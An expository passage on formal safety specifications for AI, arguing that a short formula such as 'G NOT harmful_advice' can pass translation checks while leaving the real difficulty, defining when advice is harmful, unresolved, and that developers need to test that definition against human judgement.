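Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers. Examples include avoiding collisions, keeping a drone within a safe region, and checking the software of medical devices. These systems have a limited set of sensors and actions, and engineers know roughly what each one does. The checks have worked on such systems before. For example, the solver found two suspicious requirements in the published dialysis specification. Grounding, missing requirements and conflicts between rules still need separate work, but people can list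 the symbols and test each one on the machine.

Some safety properties of advanced AI may be almost as narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

A claim such as "this assistant never gives harmful advice" is different. Its formula could be as short as this:

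`G NOT harmful_advice`

A language model would be unlikely to mistranslate this sentence. The formula parses, forbids something, and matches the sentence word for word. Independent translations would probably agree, and an expert could read the formula in seconds. But it could pass every check without resolving the main difficulty, which is deciding when `harmful_advice` is true.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a specification forbidding an assistant from giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. They consider requiring instead that the assistant never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This needs less knowledge of the world, but someone would have to extract the assistant's beliefs reliably, which is difficult with a black-box model.

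The success rates for spacecraft requirements or robot queries are therefore not evidence for such a claim, because those studies measured whether a formula had the right structure and symbols, which is the easy part here. A developer who makes the claim would need to report how often the definition of `harmful_advice` agrees with people's judgement, including on advice deliberately chosen to fool it.
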